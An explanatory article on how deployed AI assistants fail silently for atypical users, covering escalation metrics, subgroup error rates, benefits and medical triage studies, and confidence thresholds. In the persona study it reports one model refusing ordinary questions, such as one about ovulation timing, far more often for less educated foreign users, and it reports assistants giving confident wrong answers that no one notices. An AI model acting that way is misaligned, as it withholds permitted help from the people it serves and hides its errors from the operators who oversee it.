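# Detecting silent failure on atypical users when a deployed assistant rarely escalates to humans

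## What a silent failure is and why averages hide it

Tax authorities, benefits agencies and many companies use software called assistants to answer questions that the public used to ask staff. A person describes a situation or asks a question, by text or voice, and the assistant replies. Some assistants pick from replies that staff wrote beforehand. Newer ones write replies with a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce plausible answers. Most assistants can also pass a case to a human, which is called escalation.

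A silent failure is a wrong or unusable answer that triggers no escalation, complaint or alarm. The person leaves with a mistaken idea of which form to file or which medicine to avoid, and the operator (the body that runs the assistant) records an ordinary session. Researchers define such failures slightly differently. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of chat logs in which most failures were of this kind, uses "invisible" only for failures that the user did not catch or react to. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents for disabled people, focuses on the system's behaviour, where it acts on wrong information without revealing its uncertainty or its source, and the user has no easy way to check. For an operator, a failure is silent if no signal arrives, even when the user realises that the advice is wrong, closes the window and rings a charity instead.

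Anyone can experience a silent failure, but atypical users are more likely to. An atypical user is a person whose situation, language or way of speaking was rare or absent in the data on which developers trained and tested the assistant. The assistant therefore had little relevant data to learn from, and its developers had little chance to notice the problem in testing. More testing before release helps only up to a point. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US standards institute NIST, that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that methods for monitoring systems after release are still immature.

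### Four outcomes, of which an operator can tell two apart

Every case ends in one of four ways, depending on whether the assistant answers and whether its answer is (or would have been) right.

| Outcome | What the operator normally sees |
|---|---|
| Answered rightly | A closed session |
| Answered wrongly | A closed session, unless the user objects |
| Escalated needlessly | A case with a member of staff, who can tell that the assistant would have coped |
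| Escalated rightly | A case with a member of staff, who can tell that it needed a person |

Operators can therefore see when an overcautious assistant uses paid staff time on easy cases, but they can't tell an overconfident assistant's failures from its successes. If they adjust the system based on what they can see, they will tend to make it escalate less.

Commercial software can count silent failures as resolved. In Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building assistants, the main outcomes of a session are resolved, escalated and abandoned. According to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness*, a session with a generative assistant counts as "Resolved implied" when it times out and no plan is still waiting for the user's input. That category includes users who believed a wrong answer as well as those who received a right one.

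The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has had even less data to review. Its collection department runs a chatbot with preprogrammed replies for people who owe tax. When a session ends without escalation, the chatbot asks the taxpayer two short survey questions. IRS officials told the Treasury's tax inspectorate (TIGTA) that they neither collect nor review the responses, according to *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (TIGTA, 2026). The department also had no performance measures for the chatbot. When the auditors tried the chatbot themselves, it failed to recognise or gave an insufficient response to 44 of the 53 keywords they typed into the search box.

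### Three ways of being atypical

**Rare facts.** The person's circumstances are unusual: an uncommon illness, or a household covered by one obscure paragraph of the benefit rules. The effect can be measured cleanly in diagnosis, because researchers can sort diseases by how common they are. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), eight small open models ranked the correct disease first in about 40% of cases when the disease was less rare, and in 5% or fewer when it was ultra-rare. Larger models narrowed the gap but did not close it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 18.6% on the ultra-rare cases, and 22.4% with step-by-step reasoning. The drop shrinks to between twofold and sixfold if every disease, rather than every case, gets equal weight. That is still a large difference, and it affects people whose own doctors may never have seen their illness.

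**Rare expression.** A person may ask about ordinary facts in unusual wording because they write in a second language, speak a dialect or have a disability that affects speech or typing. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) gave several models the same test of factual knowledge in standard English and in the English of second-language speakers. ChatGPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, scored 85.7% on the standard version and between 68.8% (Arabic speakers) and 73.7% (French speakers) on the second-language versions. With the highest level of typing errors added, the score for Arabic speakers fell to 64.1%.

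Open-ended tasks show a related gap. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, derived 190,911 variants from real requests for help with writing and ran them through 34 open-weight models. The models mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the requests, though not their misspellings, and the least fluent requests drew substantially worse responses overall. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that individual grammar rules of African American, Indian, Singaporean and other Englishes lowered accuracy significantly, though in older and mostly small models. The obstacle can also be in the interface. The Spanish version of the IRS chatbot had no search box at the time of the audit, so a Spanish speaker whose problem was missing from the menu could not type it in.

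Questions about uncommon facts are often also expressed in uncommon ways. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark on which models did well on everyday questions about the United States and worse on questions about Ethiopia asked in Amharic.

A person whose features are all common can also be atypical, because the combination is rare. Stokes, Guthrie and colleagues (2021), in *Multimorbidity combinations, costs of hospital care and potentially preventable emergency admissions*, looked for 28 chronic conditions in the records of 8.4 million hospital patients in England. Many of the conditions are familiar, such as high blood pressure, which more than a quarter of the patients had. About 2.7 million patients had two or more of the conditions, in 63,124 different combinations, an average of about 42 patients per combination. The pairing that cost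 hospitals most in total, diabetes and high blood pressure with none of the other conditions, accounted for only 6.39% of these patients.

An older study illustrates the mechanism. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) examined whether the US Air Force could design clothing and equipment around an average airman. He took ten body measurements of 4,063 men and counted a man as average on a measurement if he fell in roughly the middle 30%. On height, 1,055 men qualified. Adding chest circumference left 302, and adding sleeve length left 143. Only about 82 would have remained at that point if the measurements had been unrelated, but large men tend to be large all over. Even so, no one was average on all ten measurements.

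Whether someone counts as atypical thus depends on how many features bear on the answer. A question about office opening hours involves hardly any, while a question about entitlement to a benefit may involve age, income, health, housing, residence and family. No developer can test every combination, but many are harmless because an assistant that knows each rule can apply the rules independently. The danger comes from rules that interact, for instance when one payment reduces another.

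### Rare is not the same as misjudged

Machine-learning researchers describe unfamiliar cases as lying outside the training distribution. We can picture the training data as draws from a huge pool of possible cases, where some kinds are common and others rare. The distribution describes how often each kind turns up. A case lies outside it if draws from the pool would almost never produce one like it, such as when someone asks an assistant about a benefit that Parliament created after the training data ended.

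Atypicality is a wider notion, because a case can belong to the pool and still be scarce there. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, turn it into a number. For a language model, the atypicality of a request x is

a(x) = −log P(x),

where P(x) is the probability that the model assigns to that exact text. The less probable the wording, the higher the score. Across image and text classifiers, they found that accuracy fell as atypicality rose, and that among predictions with similar confidence the atypical ones were the more overconfident.

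That is a tendency across many cases and does not determine the outcome of any single one. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) distinguish whether an input resembles the training data from whether the model gets it right. They brightened test photographs until the pictures no longer looked like the training set, and at a moderate setting the model still classified 80% correctly, compared with 94% of the originals. The same model also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. They then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Even on pictures of objects that the model had no category for, where such a detector should do best, it typically missed more than 7% of the model's errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) also concludes that unfamiliarity is at best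 a rough proxy for error.

A model can do worse on a common kind of case than on a rarer one. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that sorts limb X-rays into normal and abnormal. Its performance was measured by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen abnormal image above a randomly chosen normal one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.98 for images showing metal hardware, which made up 11% of the abnormal group, but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%, because the signs of the disease are subtle and the training labels often missed them. These figures come from an earlier generation of image models and don't carry over to a language assistant, but an assistant's operator likewise can't learn how many unusual users got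 wrong answers just by counting those users.

### How a good average conceals a bad rate

Suppose that in one month an assistant answers 100,000 cases and escalates another 1,000. Of the answered cases, 98,000 come from typical users and 2,000 from atypical users. The error rate is 3% for typical users and 30% for atypical users. The developers then improve the system, and the error rate for typical users falls to 2%.

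| | Answered cases | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical users | 98,000 | 2,940 (3%) | 1,960 (2%) |
| Atypical users | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 600 (30%) |
| All users | 100,000 | 3,540 (3.54%) | 2,560 (2.56%) |

The overall error rate has dropped by more than a quarter, but the error rate for atypical users hasn't changed, so their share of all errors has risen from 17% to 23%.

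The overall rate is an average weighted by group size:

overall rate = 0.98 × typical rate + 0.02 × atypical rate.

Raising the atypical rate by ten percentage points therefore raises the overall rate by only 0.2 points. If the same update had raised the atypical rate from 30% to 50%, the overall rate would have been 2.96%, and the operator could have announced an improvement in good faith.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found this pattern in a widely studied chest X-ray model. Its AUC for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing the missed cases noticed that many had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. When the team scored the two groups separately, the AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Four in five of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, so the average mostly reflected patients already under treatment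 rather than the untreated minority for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

### What the escalation rate leaves open

The assistant in the example escalates 1,000 of 101,000 cases, just under 1%. Suppose another assistant with the same traffic also escalates 1,000 cases, but chooses them so well that only 100 of its 100,000 answers are wrong. The assistant in the example makes 35 times as many errors at the same escalation rate. A low escalation rate by itself is therefore not evidence that a system is either excellent or overconfident.

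Not every escalation reflects doubt about an answer. Microsoft distinguishes sessions that escalate because the user asked for a person, because the user was stuck, or because a business rule required it, such as a rule that sends any transfer above $25,000 to staff. An assistant could escalate for all of these reasons but never because it recognised an unfamiliar case.

Agencies nonetheless tend to report such figures as achievements. The US Social Security Administration said that its phone bot handled nearly 41% of calls, according to KFF Health News, but that figure doesn't show how many callers got the right answer. IRS officials credited chatbots with reducing telephone demand, but TIGTA found that the agency could not substantiate this without analysing how the chatbots performed. Even when a chatbot leaves a problem unsolved, people may stop calling because it persuaded them that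 they had no problem.

The quantity that would tell these possibilities apart is the error rate among answered cases, computed separately for each subgroup, meaning a set of users who share some characteristic:

error rate for a subgroup = wrong answers given to its members ÷ all answers given to its members.

In the example, the error rate is 3% for typical cases and 30% for atypical ones, compared with 3.54% overall. The 30% is also an average. The 2,000 atypical cases would still produce 600 errors if half came from second-language speakers with an error rate of 10% and half from people in unusual households with a rate of 50%.

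To compute any of these rates, an operator needs a label for each case it counts, meaning a trustworthy verdict on whether the answer was right, and needs to know which subgroup the user belongs to. Ordinary records seldom hold either. Copilot Studio's session list gives the time, length, number of messages, outcome, channel and any satisfaction score. The software also uses AI to rate a sample of answers on qualities such as completeness and relevance, but an answer can be complete and relevant for most people who ask a question and still be wrong for a particular user. *MSP #3*, from the Taxpayer Advocate Service within the IRS, asked the agency to adopt a measure of whether its chatbots and voicebots had resolved the taxpayer's issue. The IRS replied that it already ran satisfaction surveys.

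## How advice goes wrong for people in unusual situations

An assistant can get every rule right and still mislead someone if the answer depends on a fact the person never mentioned. For example, most households must pass two income tests to qualify for food assistance in the United States (SNAP nationally, CalFresh in California). Their gross income has to fall below one limit, and their net income, after deductions for costs such as high rent, has to fall below a lower one. A household that includes someone who is disabled or at least 60 only has to pass the net test, and it can also deduct medical costs above $35 a month.

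### One missing fact

Suppose a 62-year-old woman lives alone on $1,900 a month and pays $1,500 for rent and utilities and $135 for medicines. For simplicity, suppose also that the monthly limits for food assistance are $1,700 in gross income and $1,300 in net income. She asks an assistant if she can get food assistance, telling it only her income and that she lives alone.

1. She leaves out her age, because she has no idea that it matters.
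2. The assistant answers as if she were under 60, like most people who ask.
3. It applies the general rule. Her income is above $1,700, so it replies that she does not qualify.
4. She can't tell that the reply is wrong. The limit it mentions is real and the comparison is correct. She doesn't apply, so no official ever sees her case.

With her age included, the calculation looks like this:

| | Amount | Left over |
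|---|---|---|
| Gross income (no limit applies to her) | $1,900 | $1,900 |
| Standard deduction | −$200 | $1,700 |
| Medical costs above $35 | −$100 | $1,600 |
| Housing costs above half of what is left ($1,500 − $800) | −$700 | $900 |

Her net income is $900, well under the limit, so she qualifies if she meets the programme's other conditions.

The assistant's reply would have been right for most people who sent the same message. If nine in ten of them are under 60 and over the limit, a flat "no" is correct for 90% of them but wrong for people like her. Better knowledge of the rules can't raise that figure, because the message doesn't include her age. The assistant has to ask for it or state the exception along with the rule.

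Official procedures usually include questions about circumstances that could change the outcome. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) reproduces a real CalFresh appeal by a man who lived alone and whose income was over the gross limit. The decision went against him, but it recorded that nobody in the household was disabled or over 60. Doctors also rely on questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted.

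*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) suggests that language models answer without asking for missing information because of how they are trained. A model learns to continue text, which teaches it to build on the information it has but does little to teach it to notice what is missing. This explanation is plausible, but the paper argues for it rather than measuring it. Still, noticing a gap does seem to be a separate skill from judging a complete case. In *PSEBench* (2026), a test on hospital safety reports, some open models judged cases about as well as mid-range commercial ones but scored as low as 36.5% on detecting missing information.

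### What people leave out

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much less accurate language models' medical help becomes when members of the public ask the questions. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so its results are weak evidence about current models' medical knowledge.

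| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group was more likely than people using a model to name a relevant condition (1.76 times the odds) and did about equally well at choosing what to do.

Some of the advice went wrong because users didn't tell the model enough. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 users had opened with only part of the necessary information. Just seven of those users added more symptoms later.

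The remaining failures occurred in the models' replies and in how people used them. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so they could barely tell good suggestions from bad. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". Near-identical messages could also lead to opposite advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

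This experiment shows that people normally leave things out, even when they have all the facts on a page in front of them. If your problem is common, the assistant will often fill the gap correctly by assuming the usual case. It seems reasonable to infer that the same omission harms an atypical user more, but the study did not compare typical users with atypical ones, so it can't show how much more. Its scenarios covered common conditions, and Bean and colleagues note that results might differ for rare ones.

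Developers can't easily find these failures with simulated users either. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patients, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did, and its scores on particular scenarios were unrelated to theirs.

### The right rule for somebody else

Supplying the deciding fact doesn't always help. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 153 questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, covering three income limits in each of the 50 states and Washington, DC. Each question named the state and defined the limit exactly. The models got 48% to 68% right for pregnant women and infants, but only 21% (Claude) and 28% (GPT) for parents.

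Many of the wrong figures were real limits that applied to other people. On 25 of the 153 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current limit both times Feng asked, and Claude did so on 10. For example, GPT gave New York's limit of 405% of the federal poverty level for infants in New Mexico. A few of these matches may be coincidence, because many states have similar limits. Other answers were out of date, such as Oklahoma's 2018 figure for parents. The models worked without search tools and with little or no reasoning. An assistant that looks up the current rules should avoid many of these errors, but Feng did not test one.

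When an assistant states an income limit that is too low, the harm is harder to notice than when the limit is too high. People who wrongly believe they earn too much will not apply, whereas the agency will correct those who wrongly believe they qualify.

### Wording that changes the advice

People in the same situation may also get different advice because they write differently. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 200 patient messages, some from a Reddit health forum and some generated by GPT-4. The researchers edited the messages in nine ways without changing the clinical facts, then asked four pre-2025 models (GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med) whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician or have a test or referral.

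A language model's answers vary even when the message stays the same, so the team measured only the change beyond that normal variation. The table gives the results in percentage points for the question about managing at home.

| Edit | Extra changes in the advice | Extra cases wrongly switched to self-care |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
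| Dramatic or slangy language | 12.9 | 5.9 |

Overall accuracy did not change, so some answers must have improved while others became dangerous. The edits also led to more errors for women than for men on several measures. However, the method has some weaknesses. Llama-3-8B wrote several of the edits and sorted the models' answers into categories, although the researchers checked samples by hand. Doctors' verdicts were available for only 60% to 80% of the cases.

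*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, added a comparison with doctors. The team edited the tone or the gender cues of patient descriptions and collected 7,356 judgements from ten physicians. Because such edits might accidentally change the medical facts, the team looked separately at cases where most doctors gave the same recommendation before and after the edit. On those cases, the doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. MedGemma-27B lost only 1.3 points, but it had the lowest accuracy to begin with.

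The sensitivity to wording therefore held up on a second set of models, though none were among the leading models of 2026. But the edits shifted the advice towards staying at home in the 2025 study, whereas in the follow-up the models tended to recommend unnecessary care and the edits made this worse. Unnecessary care is easier to detect, because a patient who seeks it meets a clinician who can spot the mistake, while a patient who stays at home may not.

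Tone may not be the main problem, either. *Green Shielding* (2026) found that adding anxiety to medical questions or rewriting them in the first person affected accuracy less than changing their content or format did. Hiding the multiple-choice options cut accuracy by 22.2% on one standard set of exam questions.

### Who the user appears to be

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave models the same questions with different descriptions of the person asking. They placed a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. One biography described a Harvard-trained neuroscientist, another a Texan with little schooling, and another a man from a Russian village who spoke limited English. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B, which are now several generations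 old.

On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. The effects were largest for Claude Opus and for combinations of traits. In one comparison, Opus answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly with no biography, 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian, 91.7% for an American with little education and 69.3% for an Iranian with little education.

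Refusals explain part of this, since they counted against accuracy. Claude Opus refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It refused to tell one of these users which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs on, a question it answered correctly for everyone else. Users who are refused can at least see that they still need an answer.

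The pattern varied considerably across models. GPT-4 almost never refused, and its accuracy in the same comparison did not differ significantly between users. Llama 3 did better on the misconception questions with the biography of the less educated Iranian (50.1%) than with no biography (44.1%). We should therefore be wary of assuming that models generally do worse for disadvantaged users, or that an assistant built on one model has the same faults as one built on another.

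Because the questions were identical, the biographies must have caused the differences. But few people introduce themselves like this before asking a question, though assistants that remember details from earlier conversations could make the set-up more realistic. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that their generated biographies were caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. Real users with little education or limited English also differ in what they ask, what they leave out and whether they follow up, so the true gap could be smaller or larger. The test of second-language English described earlier comes closer to natural use because it changed the wording of the questions, and it found a clear gap in a much newer model.

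A gap in accuracy also need not produce an equal gap in harm. A rough formula for the harm per question is:

expected harm = chance of a wrong answer × chance that the person acts on it × cost if they do.

Suppose one group gets wrong answers 15% of the time and acts on a fifth of them, while another gets wrong answers 10% of the time and acts on half. If each wrong answer acted on does equal harm, the second group is harmed more (on 5% of questions, against 3%) even though it gets fewer wrong answers. People with no doctor or adviser to consult may well be more likely to act on what an assistant tells them. The persona and wording studies measured only error rates, which leave out how often people act on wrong answers and how much harm results. A wrong answer about the water cycle does much less harm than one about chest pain.

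### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Newer models do better on many tests, but no published study appears to show that the gap for unusual cases has closed. Much of the recent evidence concerns triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

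*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a 2026 test on respiratory questions. A third of the 150 answers from each model concerned high-risk cases. The table shows how often the recommended urgency was right or acceptable, which gives a sense of current averages.

| | All cases | High-risk cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
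| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 84% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0% | 72% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 | 75.3% | 62% | 82% |

The model with the best average also had the smallest gap, which is some reason for optimism. But ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8% of the high-risk cases, and Grok 4.1 did so in 22%. This is only indirect evidence about atypical users, because high-risk cases are not necessarily unusual.

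Newer models don't always give better advice. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 real cases from an online community to 22 ChatGPT models, up to GPT-5.2, and repeated each case ten times. They found no overall improvement with newer releases. One of the older models, o1-mini, scored highest, at 74%. In most errors, the model recommended more care than necessary. Only two of the cases were emergencies, so the study provides little evidence about how often models miss emergencies.

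In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 written cases in 16 versions each. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). All 64 responses came from four written cases of two conditions, an asthma attack and a diabetic emergency called ketoacidosis. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, it missed none of 128. This looks like what we would expect if the assistant recognises classic presentations but struggles when urgency depends on how an illness is developing, though two conditions are too few to be sure.

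Details that should not have mattered sometimes changed the responses. When the message mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases shifted 13.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% otherwise. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a crisis line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when it also included normal test results. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex, but their data are compatible with anything from 8 points less undertreatment of Black patients to 14 points more, so a meaningful racial gap remains possible.

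Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, challenged the 52% figure. The original test had forced the assistant to choose one of four letters and forbidden it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro's team ran the same four emergency cases on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models recommended too little urgency 17% of the time with the original prompt, 50% when they answered a patient-style message in free text, and 21% when they answered the same message with a single letter. Every free-text "miss" was advice to see a doctor within a day or two, often the same day, with instructions on when to go to hospital instead. A clinician who reviewed two of these answers considered them safe. The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people with emergencies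 get dangerous advice.

The same experiment gives the best recent evidence on the effect of missing facts. Across all 60 cases, the free-text answers were right 84.7% of the time when the message included measurements or test results, and 72.6% when it gave only symptoms and history. Accuracy fell for all six models. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the original test kept the same "correct" answer after removing the measurements, and a doctor with less information might reasonably decide differently.

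Current models may handle missing facts better than the four steps above suggest. By a keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice conditional on something the patient had not mentioned, such as a blood sugar reading, and 37% asked at least one question. A conditional answer would have told the 62-year-old woman that the gross limit doesn't apply to people her age. But it helps only if the user notices the condition and acts on it, and Bean's participants were poor at picking out what mattered from a longer reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues scored only the first reply, so their test can't show what happens next. They call for tests in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted answers before anyone scores its advice.

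## How a confidence threshold treats different groups

An assistant that lacks a fact or misjudges a rule can avoid misleading anyone by passing the case to a person. Many systems use a confidence threshold to decide when to do this. The model gives each possible answer a score, and the system answers only if the best score is high enough. Researchers call this selective prediction and call a decision not to answer an abstention. A threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average, but it can make them less accurate for one group, or send a far larger share of another group's correct answers to staff.

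### Chow's rule

The standard rule goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957 and 1970. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, set it out as a problem of cost. A wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs c, a number between 0 and 1. The system should minimise

P(answered and wrong) + c × P(abstained).

Suppose the model's best answer has probability p of being right. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for abstaining, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the model should answer when p is at least 1 − c. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a transfer to staff, c is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9.

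The rule assumes that p is the true probability. In practice, a classifier (a program that picks one option from a fixed list) only estimates p, usually as the probability it assigns to its top option. Language models that write free text have no such list, so they need another way to estimate confidence, but the same reasoning about trade-offs applies.

Two quantities describe what happens at a threshold t:

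coverage = P(confidence ≥ t)

selective error = P(wrong, given that confidence ≥ t).

Coverage is the share of cases the system answers itself, and selective error is the error rate among those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and normally lowers selective error too. A risk-coverage curve plots the two at every threshold. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) gives two points on such a curve for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on English medical exam questions. The model got 43.9% wrong when it answered every question, and 9.8% wrong when it answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about.

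A threshold also holds back some answers that were right. Their share of all cases is

P(correct and deferred) = accuracy − coverage × (1 − selective error),

where "deferred" means passed to a person and accuracy counts the model's top option in every case, whether or not the system used it. The product on the right is the share of cases that the system answered rightly. Subtracting it from accuracy leaves the right answers that nobody received.

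We can check this with data from Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, who sent short requests for a virtual assistant to OpenAI's gpt-6-luna with a threshold of 0.9. For English, 78% − 59% × (1 − 0.051) = 22%. For Swahili, 66% − 36% × (1 − 0.058) = 32%. Both results match the shares they reported. The same figures give all four outcomes that a case can have:

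| Per 100 requests | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Answered rightly | 56 | 34 |
| Answered wrongly | 3 | 2 |
| Escalated needlessly | 22 | 32 |
| Escalated rightly | 19 | 32 |

The model was less accurate in Swahili, but the threshold caught nearly all of the extra errors. However, it also sent a third of Swahili speakers' requests to a person even though the model had the right answer.

### When confident errors survive

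A confidence threshold can only catch errors with low confidence scores. If an assistant handles 10,000 cases from typical users and 200 from atypical users, and its wrong answers to atypical users are often confident, the threshold will often miss those errors.

| | Typical | Atypical | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, no threshold | 9,000 | 120 | 9,120 |
| Wrong answers, no threshold | 1,000 | 80 | 1,080 |
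| Error rate, no threshold | 10% | 40% | 10.6% |
| Right answers above the threshold | 8,000 | 40 | 8,040 |
| Wrong answers above the threshold | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Selective error | 2.4% | 50% | 2.9% |

Among the answers still given, the overall error rate falls by almost three quarters, while the rate for atypical users rises from 40% to 50%. A group's error rate rises whenever the threshold removes a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. For atypical users, it removes two thirds of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. A threshold never creates new errors, and fewer atypical users are misled in total (40 instead of 80).

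In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect in five datasets. They chose data in which models tend to rely on a misleading clue, something that often accompanies the right answer but isn't the reason for it. For example, many patients with pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) have a chest tube or another support device, so a model may learn to detect the device, like the model for collapsed lungs described earlier. The researchers grouped the data by each combination of right answer and clue, such as patients who had an effusion but no device. They then raised the threshold and tracked the group with the lowest initial accuracy.

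| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Worst group's accuracy as the threshold rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (202,599 photos) | Hair colour | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds (11,788 photos) | Waterbird or landbird | Background of water or land | Rose and fell |
| CheXpert-device (156,848 X-rays) | Pleural effusion | Support device | Rose and fell |
| CivilComments (448,000 comments) | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity | Rose and fell |
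| MultiNLI (412,349 sentence pairs) | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. Even on MultiNLI, where the threshold helped every group, it helped the worst group least. When the model answered only half of all cases, that group's accuracy had risen from 65% to 75%, while the second-worst group's had risen from 77% to 95%. On the three datasets with mixed results, the worst group gained at most 10 percentage points before so few answers remained that the estimates became unreliable, according to the team's post on the Stanford AI Lab blog.

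### The margin distribution

To explain these patterns, Jones and colleagues combined confidence and correctness into one number, the margin. They first rescaled confidence so that an even guess between two options scores 0:

confidence = ½ log(p / (1 − p)).

The margin equals the confidence if the answer is right, and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A confident error therefore has a large negative margin. A threshold τ on this scale removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ, leaving the right answers above τ and the wrong ones below −τ. If F(m) is the share of a group's cases with a margin of m or less, the group's accuracy among answered cases is

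A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

Whether a higher threshold helps thus depends on how quickly the two tails shrink. Jones and colleagues proved a theorem for distributions that are symmetric around their mean and "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of F curves downwards everywhere below the mean, as it does for a bell curve. For a group with such a distribution, accuracy keeps rising with the threshold if it was at least 50% without one, and keeps falling if it was below 50%.

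Two groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 illustrate this. If a group's average margin is 1.5, its accuracy rises from 93% with no threshold to 99% at τ = 1. If the average margin is −0.25, accuracy falls from 40% to 32%. In the second group, wrong answers outnumber correct ones at every threshold.

The atypical users in the earlier example started at 60% accuracy, so the theorem would predict an improvement if their margins were symmetric. Their margins were asymmetric because too many of the errors were confident. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device look similar to these users. They also started above 50% accuracy, but their margins had a longer tail on the wrong side, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

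A group can also become more accurate and still fall further behind. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared the real system at each threshold with a neutral baseline that kept the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but picked them at random, regardless of group. The real systems did substantially worse than this baseline on the worst group. Jones and colleagues also proved that when two groups' margins have the same log-concave shape and one is shifted towards error, the weaker group never beats the baseline at any threshold. A threshold can therefore favour everyone else just because the model is worse at one group's cases, even if it isn't peculiarly overconfident about that group.

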